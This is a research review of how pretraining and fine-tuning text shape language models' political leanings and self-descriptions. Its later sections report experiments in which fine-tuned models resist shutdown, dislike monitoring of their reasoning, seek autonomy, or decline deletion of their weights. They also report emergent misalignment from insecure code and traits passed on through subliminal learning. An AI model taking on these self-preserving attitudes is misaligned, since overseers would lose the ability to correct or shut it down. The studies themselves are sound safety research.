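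All three sets of documents raised the win rate, including the ordinary web pages, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news raised it most. The difference between scripted news and the matched news is the best estimate of what the scripting itself adds, although the matching used broad topics such as "business and finance". The result replicated with Llama 3.1 8B.

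Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 6,400 of them come to about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. The effect is less alarming than that small amount suggests, because the conditions favoured it. This text came last in training, and later examples usually influence a model more than earlier ones. The model had also been trained on hardly any other Chinese text. The same articles might have much less effect if they were scattered through a large corpus with plenty of Chinese. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

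The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial models, so in studies 4 and 5 they changed the language of the question, on the theory that a model draws more on Chinese text when prompted in Chinese. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, one of which had been translated to hide which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. When a model judged the answers instead, the rate for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus.

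This shows that the language of the prompt changes the answer, but attributing the change to state media is an inference. People may write more favorably about China in Chinese than in English even when no official has scripted them, and a company's post-training may work differently in each language.

Study 6 extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable models were to that country in its own language relative to English. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States or China asked in the same languages, which rules out a general tendency to answer more positively in those languages. But the countries in the sample, which include Turkmenistan and Norway, also differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

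Study 3 shows that political text in pretraining can change political answers. It is less clear whether English-language writing about wages or taxes has a comparable effect. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of one kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. Left-leaning writing in English comes from many authors who phrase things differently and argue with one another, and English dominates most corpora.

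### An earlier experiment with left and right

In an older experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on six English corpora: left-wing, centrist and right-wing sets of news articles and of Reddit posts. They then placed the models on the Political Compass. RoBERTa fills in blanks and does not write replies, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

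Training on left-leaning or right-leaning text generally moved the models in that direction. The largest shift was RoBERTa's, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, the news corpora moved the social score by 0.64 points on average and the Reddit corpora by 1.60.

An average shift of 0.64 is no bigger than those Debevc and colleagues often got by changing only the language of the test, though a six-point shift is hard to dismiss. Feng and colleagues suggested that a model's initial lean is hard to alter, perhaps because they added too little text. The experiment was important because it started this line of work, but neither model could hold a conversation, so its numbers are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

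### Which stage produces the lean?

Researchers also disagree about whether the left lean of today's assistants comes from pretraining at all. In David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), chat models mostly leaned left, while base models scored near the centre and often answered incoherently. This suggests that post-training creates the lean. But Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leans in the same directions as its later versions, though with a different strength.

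The way the researchers measured the lean can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a model's answers depends on what the statement means, and that those answers have an average stance $s$. The rest come from habits, such as agreeing with everything, and have an average stance $h$. The score is then

$$\text{score} = q\,s + (1-q)\,h$$

If the researchers also ask the opposite of each statement, the habits roughly cancel and leave $q\,s$. Suppose a model has $s = 0.6$. If the base model answers meaningfully a fifth of the time ($q = 0.2$), it scores 0.12, which would pass for neutral on a short questionnaire. After post-training teaches it to answer questions, $q$ might rise to 0.9 and the score to 0.54. The lean would then seem to come from post-training, even though $s$ stayed at 0.6.

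If $q$ is about the same for every issue, it doesn't affect a correlation across issues. So Ceron and colleagues could find a correlation of 0.92 in a base model that would look centrist on an ordinary test, and their results and Rozado's can both be correct. Rozado's base models are weak evidence that pretraining leaves a model neutral.

Post-training may still increase $s$ as well as $q$. OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data is far more lopsided than its pretraining corpus, and the fine-tuning documents express significantly stronger stances on five of the eight issues. Comparing a base model with its chat version can't separate an increase in $s$ from an increase in $q$.

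Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, made that kind of comparison for only one pair of models, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Across 12 political and psychological scales, the chat version scored 11% more liberal on average. It was more liberal on seven scales, more conservative on four and unchanged on one. The average depends heavily on a scale of sexist attitudes, where the gap was 95% of the possible range. Without that scale, the average falls to about 3%.

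The base model's score on that scale is also suspicious. It strongly agreed with every statement and scored 68 out of 72 for right-wing authoritarianism, yet it got the most liberal score possible on a Pew scale that offers pairs of options. That combination is hard to imagine in a person, but a model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown could easily produce the first two scores. In that case, the "liberal shift" from fine-tuning would partly be the model losing its tendency to agree.

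Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chat models to estimate how much fine-tuning had contributed to their lean, and the estimates again averaged 11%. The models have no record of their own training, as the researchers acknowledge, so their estimates probably reflect what people have written about the subject.

A better test would hold post-training fixed and vary the earlier text, as study 3 in Waight and colleagues does. All the copies of Llama 2 had the same instruction fine-tuning, and the effect of the scripted news was still there afterwards. The effect became smaller when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese. Post-training therefore did not erase the effect of the pretraining text, but the choice of post-training data changed its strength. None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment for the left lean in English, and the reasonable guess is that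 both stages contribute in unknown proportions.

### Would any harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from what developers are trying to achieve, whatever the corpus contains. Alignment, in his use of the word, means training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest. He holds that a harmless and honest model must lean left, for two reasons:

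1. Guidelines on harm put care and fairness first, and these are the values that liberals emphasise. The guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
2. Honesty requires a model to follow the best evidence. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so a truthful model will contradict that side more often. He cites research in which making models more truthful also moved them left.

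He concludes that researchers who call the lean a bias and want to remove it are in effect arguing against alignment.

The descriptive part of the argument has some support. When Neuman and colleagues asked seven assistants to rank five moral values, all seven put care first and fairness second. But the argument supports "likely" much better than "must". An honest model has to say that vaccines work, but it could argue for or against the state paying for childcare three days a week, or lay out both sides, without lying or hurting anybody.

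A rule against harm doesn't by itself produce left-wing answers either, because conservatives also appeal to harm, for example when they oppose abortion or want longer prison sentences. The people who write the guidelines and rate the replies decide which harms count and how much, and they could decide differently. Hagendorff supports his case with studies of liberals' and conservatives' personalities and their governments' records, but averages across groups or governments don't show which answer to a given policy question is harmless.

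The measurements don't fit Hagendorff's claim of inevitability well. Neuman and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable lean on average across their 12 scales, although they scored each model against its own estimate of a typical American. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence from a self-declared conservative made six assistants side with Republicans on most of the divisive questions. Hagendorff could reply that the assistants were flattering the user and so weren't being honest. He would then have to show that the Republican answers were false or harmful, and most of them were opinions about policy.

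He also assumes, citing Rozado among others, that the lean mostly arises in post-training, though OLMo 3's base model is evidence against that. He is probably still right that current guidelines push models somewhat to the left, on top of whatever they learned from the corpus.

These studies all concern the link between training text and political answers. Ceron and colleagues tested policy statements, Feng and colleagues used the Political Compass, and Waight and colleagues wrote questions about leaders, institutions and countries. Neuman and colleagues came closest to asking about the model itself when they asked assistants to explain their own political answers. Gemini replied that it has no personal values, and ChatGPT cited its fine-tuning. But they didn't compare such replies between models trained on different corpora, and none of these studies asked a model about its work, its treatment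 or being shut down.

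## Can fine-tuning on slanted text change a model's outlook beyond the topic trained on?

Political training text could still affect a model's self-description if its influence spreads to subjects the text never mentions. The cheapest way to test for this is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small dataset. In the best-known case, which isn't political, Betley and colleagues (first published in 2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions as well. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with their paper, this didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

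### Economics answers and views on crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, looked for the same kind of spread after training on mild political text. They took 200 economics questions and produced a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, all in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth because rich people hold most of both. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

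They also built datasets closer to what a company might use. Two contain answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance, one slanted right and the other left. Another contains answers to 50 questions about workplace policy, written in the voice of a consultant who cares about equity. Asked about making everyone return to the office, the consultant urges caution because the rule would fall hardest on carers and disabled staff.

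Graham and colleagues tested the models on about 500 prompts, on subjects from criminal justice to holidays and food. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). To get the shift, they subtracted the original GPT-4.1's average score on a prompt from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta(m) = \bar{s}(m) - \bar{s}(m_0)$$

Here $m$ is the fine-tuned model, $m_0$ is the original and $\bar{s}$ is a score averaged over repeated answers. The breadth of the generalisation is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

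Both economics models shifted in all ten ideological categories, which included health, education and history before 1900. Their answers to 46 control questions about hobbies and practical skills hardly changed.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other topics (left is positive) | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 | 28% |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 | 1% |
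| Right-leaning practical finance | 62 | −0.14 | 8% |
| Left-leaning practical finance | 62 | +0.13 | 0% |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.15 | 0% |

The last column comes from eight questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", each asked 20 times. GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer to these before fine-tuning. The 28% has a wide 95% interval, 7% to 48%, because the rate varied so much between questions. The rate was 70% for the question about Jewish people and zero for the one about women in leadership.

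A model might be biased when it judges related models, so Graham and colleagues also gave the models 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, which can be scored without a judge. The left-trained economics model picked the left-coded option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%, which is strong evidence that the spread is real.

It is less clear how much of the change comes from the slant. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, by about 0.05 on average across the ten ideological categories. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's starting point. But training on the same answers rewritten in a chatty assistant's tone hardly moved the model, so the academic tone probably caused some of that shift. If the balanced model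 is used as the baseline, the rightward shift is about a quarter smaller and the leftward shift about a quarter larger.

The balanced control matters even more in their replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Gemma's score from the judge moved by −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics answers, +0.09 after left-leaning ones and −0.06 after balanced ones, so balanced training moved it further right than right-leaning training did. In the forced choices, right-leaning training had the larger effect, lowering Gemma's share of left-coded picks by 18 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 after balanced training.

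Mixing slanted text with ordinary text weakens the effect. When Graham and colleagues combined the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones about programming and household tasks, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, and the right-trained one still differed significantly in only two of the ten categories. Developers usually train an assistant on a far more varied mixture, so slanted text in it should have less influence than these experiments suggest.

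### Does fine-tuning add anything to prompting?

GPT-4.1 may already associate low taxes with tough views on crime, in which case fine-tuning would only bring out a link that was there before. Graham and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompting, which means putting examples in the prompt and leaving the model's parameters alone. They showed the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to continue with the same perspective and values on every topic. What they call amplification is the gap between the two shifts:

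$$A = \bar\Delta(m_{\text{tuned}}) - \bar\Delta(m_{\text{prompted}})$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the shift averaged over the prompts in a category.

| | Economics questions not used in training | Average of the ten other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, fine-tuned | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning, five examples in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning, fine-tuned | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Left-leaning, five examples in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 |

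Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model, but this clearly holds for the left-leaning data and not for the right-leaning data. The right-leaning examples moved answers to the right on economics and almost no other topic. On criminal justice, they moved answers slightly left, by 0.07, while fine-tuning moved them 0.28 to the right. A developer who relied on few-shot prompting would have expected the right-leaning dataset to be nearly harmless.

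One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left. Left-leaning examples match how it tends to answer on other topics, and five right-leaning examples may be too few to override that tendency. Safety training may also limit the prompted model's answers, since Graham and colleagues found the largest gaps where fine-tuning produced answers that such training normally suppresses.

### Sports teams

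Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned models on data with no political content. Every training example pairs the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with the name of a team. Terry trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 98 teams from coastal US states and another on 99 teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

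Terry asked the models nine questions, fixed in advance, that had them rate things such as their support for abortion, immigration and the Republican Party from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely replies. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread theirs much more widely, and they resembled each other. They supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion. Both sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, where the original almost always gave it a 9.

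Terry then had the models explain their most unusual answers, 50 times each. Sometimes the models defended the number they had given. Other times they took it back ("My response should have been a 9"), argued for the opposite view or wrote nonsense. For example, the coastal model explained one answer on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

Terry offers two explanations that have little to do with regional politics. The original model usually denied having opinions, and the training may have taught it to express opinions of any kind. Or the training may have damaged the model, in which case the wider spread is mostly noise. The nonsense about tacos makes damage likely. A third model, trained in the same way on favourite ice creams, would have shown whether sport mattered.

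### An essay in Donald Trump's style

Another experimenter changed the style of a text but kept its subject, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace so that they sounded like Trump's tweets. The same model then labelled almost all the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The experimenter fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, the originals, and a half-and-half mixture, then gave each copy the Political Compass Test ten times.

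The model trained on the Trump-style text became significantly more authoritarian. Training on the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction. If this holds up, screening a dataset for political opinions would miss some of what shapes a model's politics.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one style and one questionnaire. Running the questionnaire ten times doesn't make up for its sensitivity to wording and answering habits. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and prompting each significantly affect models' scores on the test, and that the two interact. Trump's tweets are also emphatic, and a model that had learned only their emphasis might choose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often. That could move its score even if it still agreed and disagreed with the same statements. Training another copy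 on the same essay in an equally emphatic left-wing style would have tested this possibility.

GPT-4o-mini may also have passed on a hidden signal. In subliminal learning, one model's traits pass to another through text that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes the standard example, in which a copy of GPT-4.1 prompted to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy trained on those lists came to love owls too. It also reports that positive feelings about Stalin or Ronald Reagan can pass through normal-looking text, even between different families of models. GPT-4o-mini was imitating Trump when it rewrote Wallace, so its word choices could have carried more of Trump's politics than a reader would notice. Excerpts rewritten by a person would be a useful comparison.

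### A Marxist dataset

In an earlier study, *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) trained a model based on Meta's Llama on a dataset of openly Marxist text, using ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. He placed the model on a three-way chart by comparing its answers with synthetic liberal, conservative and Marxist answers to the same prompts.

Kronlund-Drouault also trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist text and measured how the distances between words changed in its embedding space. The model represents each word there as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to lie close together. The distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" grew from 1,523 to 5,345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385. Both changes fit Trotskyist views, but he says he cherry-picked the pairs, and he gives no comparison with a model trained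 on the same amount of other text.

These results are about Marxist topics, so they show little about spread to other subjects. Kronlund-Drouault says that training also moved some completely unrelated notions in the embedding space, which he couldn't explain. He suspects that preference optimisation mostly works near the surface, like an instruction to play a role. That is a guess, but it's worth asking of all four experiments whether training changed the model's outlook or only gave it a role to play.

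### Does a coherent persona explain these results?

Graham and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning changes a model's wider outlook at least partly by giving it a persona. Their right-leaning economics model accepted claims about race and intelligence when a prompt put them in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories. Another of their models, trained on 150 answers in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music, moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment. Moving a model along a single left-right scale can't produce that pattern, but having it imitate a particular kind of professor could.

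It would be easy to explain almost any result this way, since someone can usually think of a character who fits the answers after seeing them. A prediction made in advance is a better test. Terry made one and it failed, though the training data may be to blame. If fine-tuning on pairs of questions $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ reweights personas roughly as Bayes' rule would, then

$$p(z \mid D) \propto p(z)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

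A fan loyal to one team would almost never give the other 98 answers, so the product of the answers' probabilities is tiny for any such fan. The product is larger for a character who names a different team each time, but nobody knows how such a character votes. The economics answers, by contrast, could all come from the same person.

Some of the spread can be explained without a persona. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 49% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 36% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Being conservative gives no reason to turn right at a fork, so an association between two meanings of the same word is a better explanation than a persona.

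Studying the models' internal activity could tell us more than studying their answers. Soligo (2025) compared models that had become generally misaligned after training on insecure code, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice. The direction in their internal activity that separated misaligned from normal behaviour was very similar across the models (cosine similarity above 0.8), and removing one model's direction from the others made them behave better. This suggests that different narrow datasets can strengthen the same general trait. Graham and colleagues propose a similar test for political fine-tuning but haven't run one. Even for insecure code, a referee in the *Peer Review File* thought the evidence too weak to speak of misaligned personas, because the bad behaviour appeared in a minority of replies.

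A persona is therefore a good explanation of the economics results and a plausible one for the Trump-style essay. The sports results look more like damage to the model, and the evaluation of the Marxist model is too limited to show which explanation fits.

### Has anyone asked such a model about itself?

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on political text and then asked it about its own rights, work, shutdown or oversight. Graham and colleagues' categories include science and technology, but none concerns the model's own situation. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) recounts that fine-tuning on claims of consciousness changes what a model says about shutdown and monitoring, but those claims are already about the model.

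*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers built an automated search for small datasets that read like ordinary training examples but produce a chosen behaviour on other subjects. Their 18 target behaviours include siding with China, denying human-caused climate change, arguing against oversight and resisting shutdown. For each target, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, separately on each of 30 datasets, then tested every resulting model for all 18 behaviours.

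Among the datasets that reproduced their own target behaviour, 71% also made the model resist shutdown. This happened whatever the target was, so a pro-China model's objection to being switched off would not show that its politics were the reason. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the result, because to count, a model had to score more than three standard deviations above the average of 40 models fine-tuned on random ordinary examples.

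Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the results of an earlier version of the shutdown test by making the model more willing to engage with the question. The original model had often replied with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Terry's models may have changed in a similar way when they stopped denying that they had opinions. If so, slanted fine-tuning could change how a model describes itself because the examples contain opinions, whichever side they take.

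Some evidence also suggests that training on text about labour has narrow effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares conversations with factual-looking documents as training data. Liberal and conservative conversations shifted a model's views less as the questions moved away from politics, though they still affected its behaviour on a test of gender bias. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment changed the model's sentiment only on directly related questions. Web pages in a pretraining corpus look more like those documents than like conversations, so this result counts against the idea that reading about badly treated workers makes a model see itself as a badly treated worker. But none of the test questions were about the model's own work.

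The missing experiment, which would be inexpensive, is to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the three sets of economics answers, ask each copy about shutdown and monitoring, and give each the same tedious job. The informative comparison is between the left-trained and right-trained copies, with the balanced copy as a control. Comparing the left-trained copy only with the original GPT-4.1 would not separate the effect of left-wing economics from the effect of learning to answer without a disclaimer.

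## Where do a model's statements about itself come from, and what changes them?

Nobody has published that experiment, but several studies have examined self-description without using political text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed one model's statements about consciousness through every stage of its training. In three other experiments, researchers changed what models say about themselves and then checked what else had changed.

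### How one model came to deny having feelings

Šekrst's main subject is OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of OLMo 3. Its makers released copies saved during pretraining and after each stage of post-training, so Šekrst could give the same forty test items to all of them. They included:

- an unfinished sentence, "As an AI language model, I don't have", for which Šekrst compared the probabilities of six possible next words
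- ten questions about inner life, each placed in five contexts and answered 25 times per context
- eight chat prompts, such as "Are you conscious?", each answered 25 times.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" as the next word | 0.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Replies that speak as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
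| Asked directly: claims inner life | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Asked directly: denies it | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Told first that it has no inner life: denies it | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The probability of "feelings" rose about 200-fold during supervised fine-tuning. This measures how well established a stock phrase is, not whether it is true. Before fine-tuning, "access" had 96% of the probability, which fits ordinary English. In Dolma, a web corpus very similar to the one used to train OLMo 2, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings".

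Šekrst also counted occurrences of the disclaimer "as an AI language model". It never occurs in the Pile, Pythia's corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. That is roughly 730 copies in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,700 in the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data therefore contained only a little over twice as many copies, but they were concentrated in a much smaller dataset and appeared in an assistant's replies to a user.

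When asked directly about consciousness, the OLMo base model claimed some inner life in 30% of its replies, more often than any later version. But across pretraining it spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its replies to direct questions, so most of these claims probably belong to human characters it made up to answer the question. In the same test on Pythia, the characters included someone discussing meditation and someone giving an interview. When the OLMo base model wrote as an AI, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74% of the time.

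Preference optimisation then reduced the rate of claims remaining after fine-tuning from 25.2% to 12.4%. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it to 8.0%.

One chat prompt, which told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, produced the opposite trend. After supervised fine-tuning, 3 of 25 replies claimed consciousness, and in the released model 19 of 25 did. Both later training stages came between these measurements, so either could have caused the rise.

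Šekrst concludes that the denial is a policy that certain prompts activate, and that it doesn't express a belief.

A simpler reading is that later training made the model better at following instructions. A prompt that blames guidelines for the model's usual answer implies that the user wants the opposite one. If this reading is right, compliance changed the model's self-description, whereas people usually assume that self-description affects compliance.

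The denial also depends on the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the released model the same questions as plain text, without the template, the share of replies written in the voice of an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Claims of inner life in reply to direct questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%, close to the base model's rate.

### How much comes from the pretraining corpus?

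These results are evidence against the view that an assistant's default account of itself comes from pretraining. The probability of "feelings" stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining, then jumped after training on a dataset thousands of times smaller. Šekrst had expected pretraining to be the source, because Dolma dates from a time when the web already contained chatbot transcripts.

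Pretraining text still seems to shape a model's self-descriptions on topics that post-training doesn't cover. When Šekrst asked the released model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of 25 described a human day, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. The fine-tuning data contained many denials of consciousness and probably very little about how an AI spends its day. A tweet about a bad job is more like the diary prompt than like "Are you conscious?", so human writing about work could well influence how a model describes itself in such entries.

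Comparing training stages also has limits. Supervised fine-tuning changes many things at once, and Šekrst didn't retrain the model without the disclaimers. The model has only about a billion parameters, and the test items cover consciousness but not pay, fairness or rights. Companies also choose different self-descriptions for their models. Anthropic asks Claude, in its published constitution, to express uncertainty about its consciousness, while the released OLMo model hedged in only 12 of 1,250 replies.

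Another of Šekrst's tests shows that a corpus can seem to explain a model's behaviour without clear evidence that it does. The base model found sentences like "I feel anxious today" slightly more probable than "You feel anxious today", and fine-tuning reversed this. The fine-tuning data contains relatively fewer first-person sentences of this kind than Dolma does, which could explain the reversal. But among the seven sentence pairs Šekrst could check individually, larger changes in frequency did not go with larger changes in the model's probabilities (a correlation of −0.38). Seven pairs are too few to rule out a link, and Šekrst draws no conclusion from them.

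Šekrst argues more broadly that neither a trained denial nor a trained claim of consciousness is evidence about a model's inner life, because a report counts as testimony only if the state it describes helped to produce it. The people who rate replies for preference optimisation see only text, so they would reward the same denial whether it was true or false. Šekrst accepts that people also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but says there is independent evidence that human reports vary with the states they describe.

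Such evidence is possible for models in principle. Šekrst cites experiments by Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, who inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. The most capable models did so about 20% of the time under favourable conditions. This narrow, unreliable ability to report inserted concepts gives little reason to trust a model's account of how it feels about its work.

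### Training models to claim feelings

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. As *When AI Says It Feels* recounts, the models then expressed several attitudes that the training text never stated:

- dislike of having their reasoning monitored
- sadness about being shut down
- a desire for lasting memory and for autonomy
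- a claim to moral consideration.

The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. However, Chua and colleagues describe the models that claimed consciousness as "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks.

The persona account fits this spread well. In human writing, a character who claims to be conscious is nearly always a person, and people tend to dislike being watched and to fear death. If the fine-tuning text didn't contain these attitudes, they probably came from associations the models learned in earlier training. So pretraining may still matter even when a small dataset determines which self-description a model adopts.

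"Cooperative" is a broad term, which *When AI Says It Feels* breaks into parts that can be scored separately. The researchers gave five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and "Do you want to continue existing?" The original copy of each model scored every new answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested desires, feelings or a subjective point of view. These scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the models had no example answers to imitate.

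The researchers also trained a second version of each model with the reward reversed, so that it learned to sound less human. They repeated the training of both versions with five random seeds. When asked about the end of its existence, the human-like version of Qwen3-4B described "a sense of anxiety" and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". The less human-like version replied that as an AI it had no consciousness or emotions. The human-like models still said they were AIs when asked whether they were human.

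The results are differences between the twins:

$$D = s_{+} - s_{-} = (s_{+} - s_0) - (s_{-} - s_0)$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the score of the human-like version, $s_{-}$ the score of its twin and $s_0$ the score of the original model. The design deliberately removes any damage that training does to both versions equally. It would also hide a real change in compliance if both kinds of training caused it.

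| Difference in percentage points | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows checkable instructions | −1.66 | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.26 |
| Commits to an explicit answer | +1.69 | +0.29 | +0.54 | +0.61 | +1.95 |
| Gives the correct answer | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |
| Changes its answer when challenged | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.25 | +1.58 | +2.92 |

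For every model except the smallest, the difference in instruction-following is well within the variation between seeds. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model's descriptions of itself can change greatly with little effect on how well it follows instructions. But the test covers instructions about things like length and format. The researchers didn't measure how often the models refused ordinary requests, or whether they would stop working when told to.

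They interpret the rise in correct answers as resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But the score doesn't isolate that resistance, because it pools four conditions, including one in which the user gave no opinion and one in which the user favoured the correct answer. The scoring program also checked for the expected wording, so a model that hedged less could score higher while giving in to users just as often.

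The last row shows how often each model changed its answer after a follow-up message that disputed the answer and asked whether the model was sure. The human-like version of Llama changed its answer 45.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for its twin, while the Qwen models showed no clear difference. So training a model to express a will of its own didn't make it less likely to change its answer, and in one or two cases it did so slightly more often.

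### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed self-description without mentioning feelings at all. They fine-tuned five open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on short dialogues about what the word "I" means for the model. Each version learned one definition:

- **Weights:** the model is its exact set of parameters.
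- **Instance:** it is the process now running, with its current context.
- **Family:** it is the whole series of related models.
- **Goal:** it is whatever objective it pursues.
- **Preference:** it is its stable preferences, whatever they are.

A sixth definition added tools and memory to the parameters, bringing the total to 30 trained versions. Each definition had 1,200 dialogues, which also covered when the self ends. The Weights dialogues, for example, taught that the model ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere. Hao and Ho used another model to check that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim of consciousness.

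They then described proposals to end one of these things and asked the model to approve or decline each one. The averages below come from their results for each of the five models.

| Proposal | Original models decline | Versions that identify with the thing decline | The other four trained versions decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the parameters | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
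| Retire the model series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the objective | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report larger and more uniform effects, such as a 45-point rise for the Weights versions, and describe them as changes from the original models. Their per-model results don't support that description. On the proposal to delete the parameters, the Weights versions rose 18 points from the original models, and 45 points is close to the gap between the Weights versions and the other trained versions. Compared with the original models, the Goal versions didn't change on their own proposal, and the Preference versions became slightly more willing to accept theirs.

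The trained definition still matters, because each version defended what its definition referred to more than the other versions did. But a new self-description can make a model more or less accepting of changes to itself, depending on what it describes. Across the five proposals, the original models declined 57% of the time on average, the Family versions 33% and the Instance versions 73%.

Shutdown is an even clearer example. Hao and Ho proposed deleting the model's current deployment and giving its work to an identical copy. The original models approved 47% of the time. The Weights, Family, Goal and Preference versions approved between 74% and 95%, presumably because the thing they identified with would survive. The Instance versions approved only 11%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval among the other four versions fell to between 13% and 52%.

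Those four groups also approved more often of making an extra copy of themselves, averaging 42% to 53% compared with 15% for the original models. Approval rose in four of the five models, from 3% or less, but fell in Gemma from 69% to at most 12%. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of this is due to chance.

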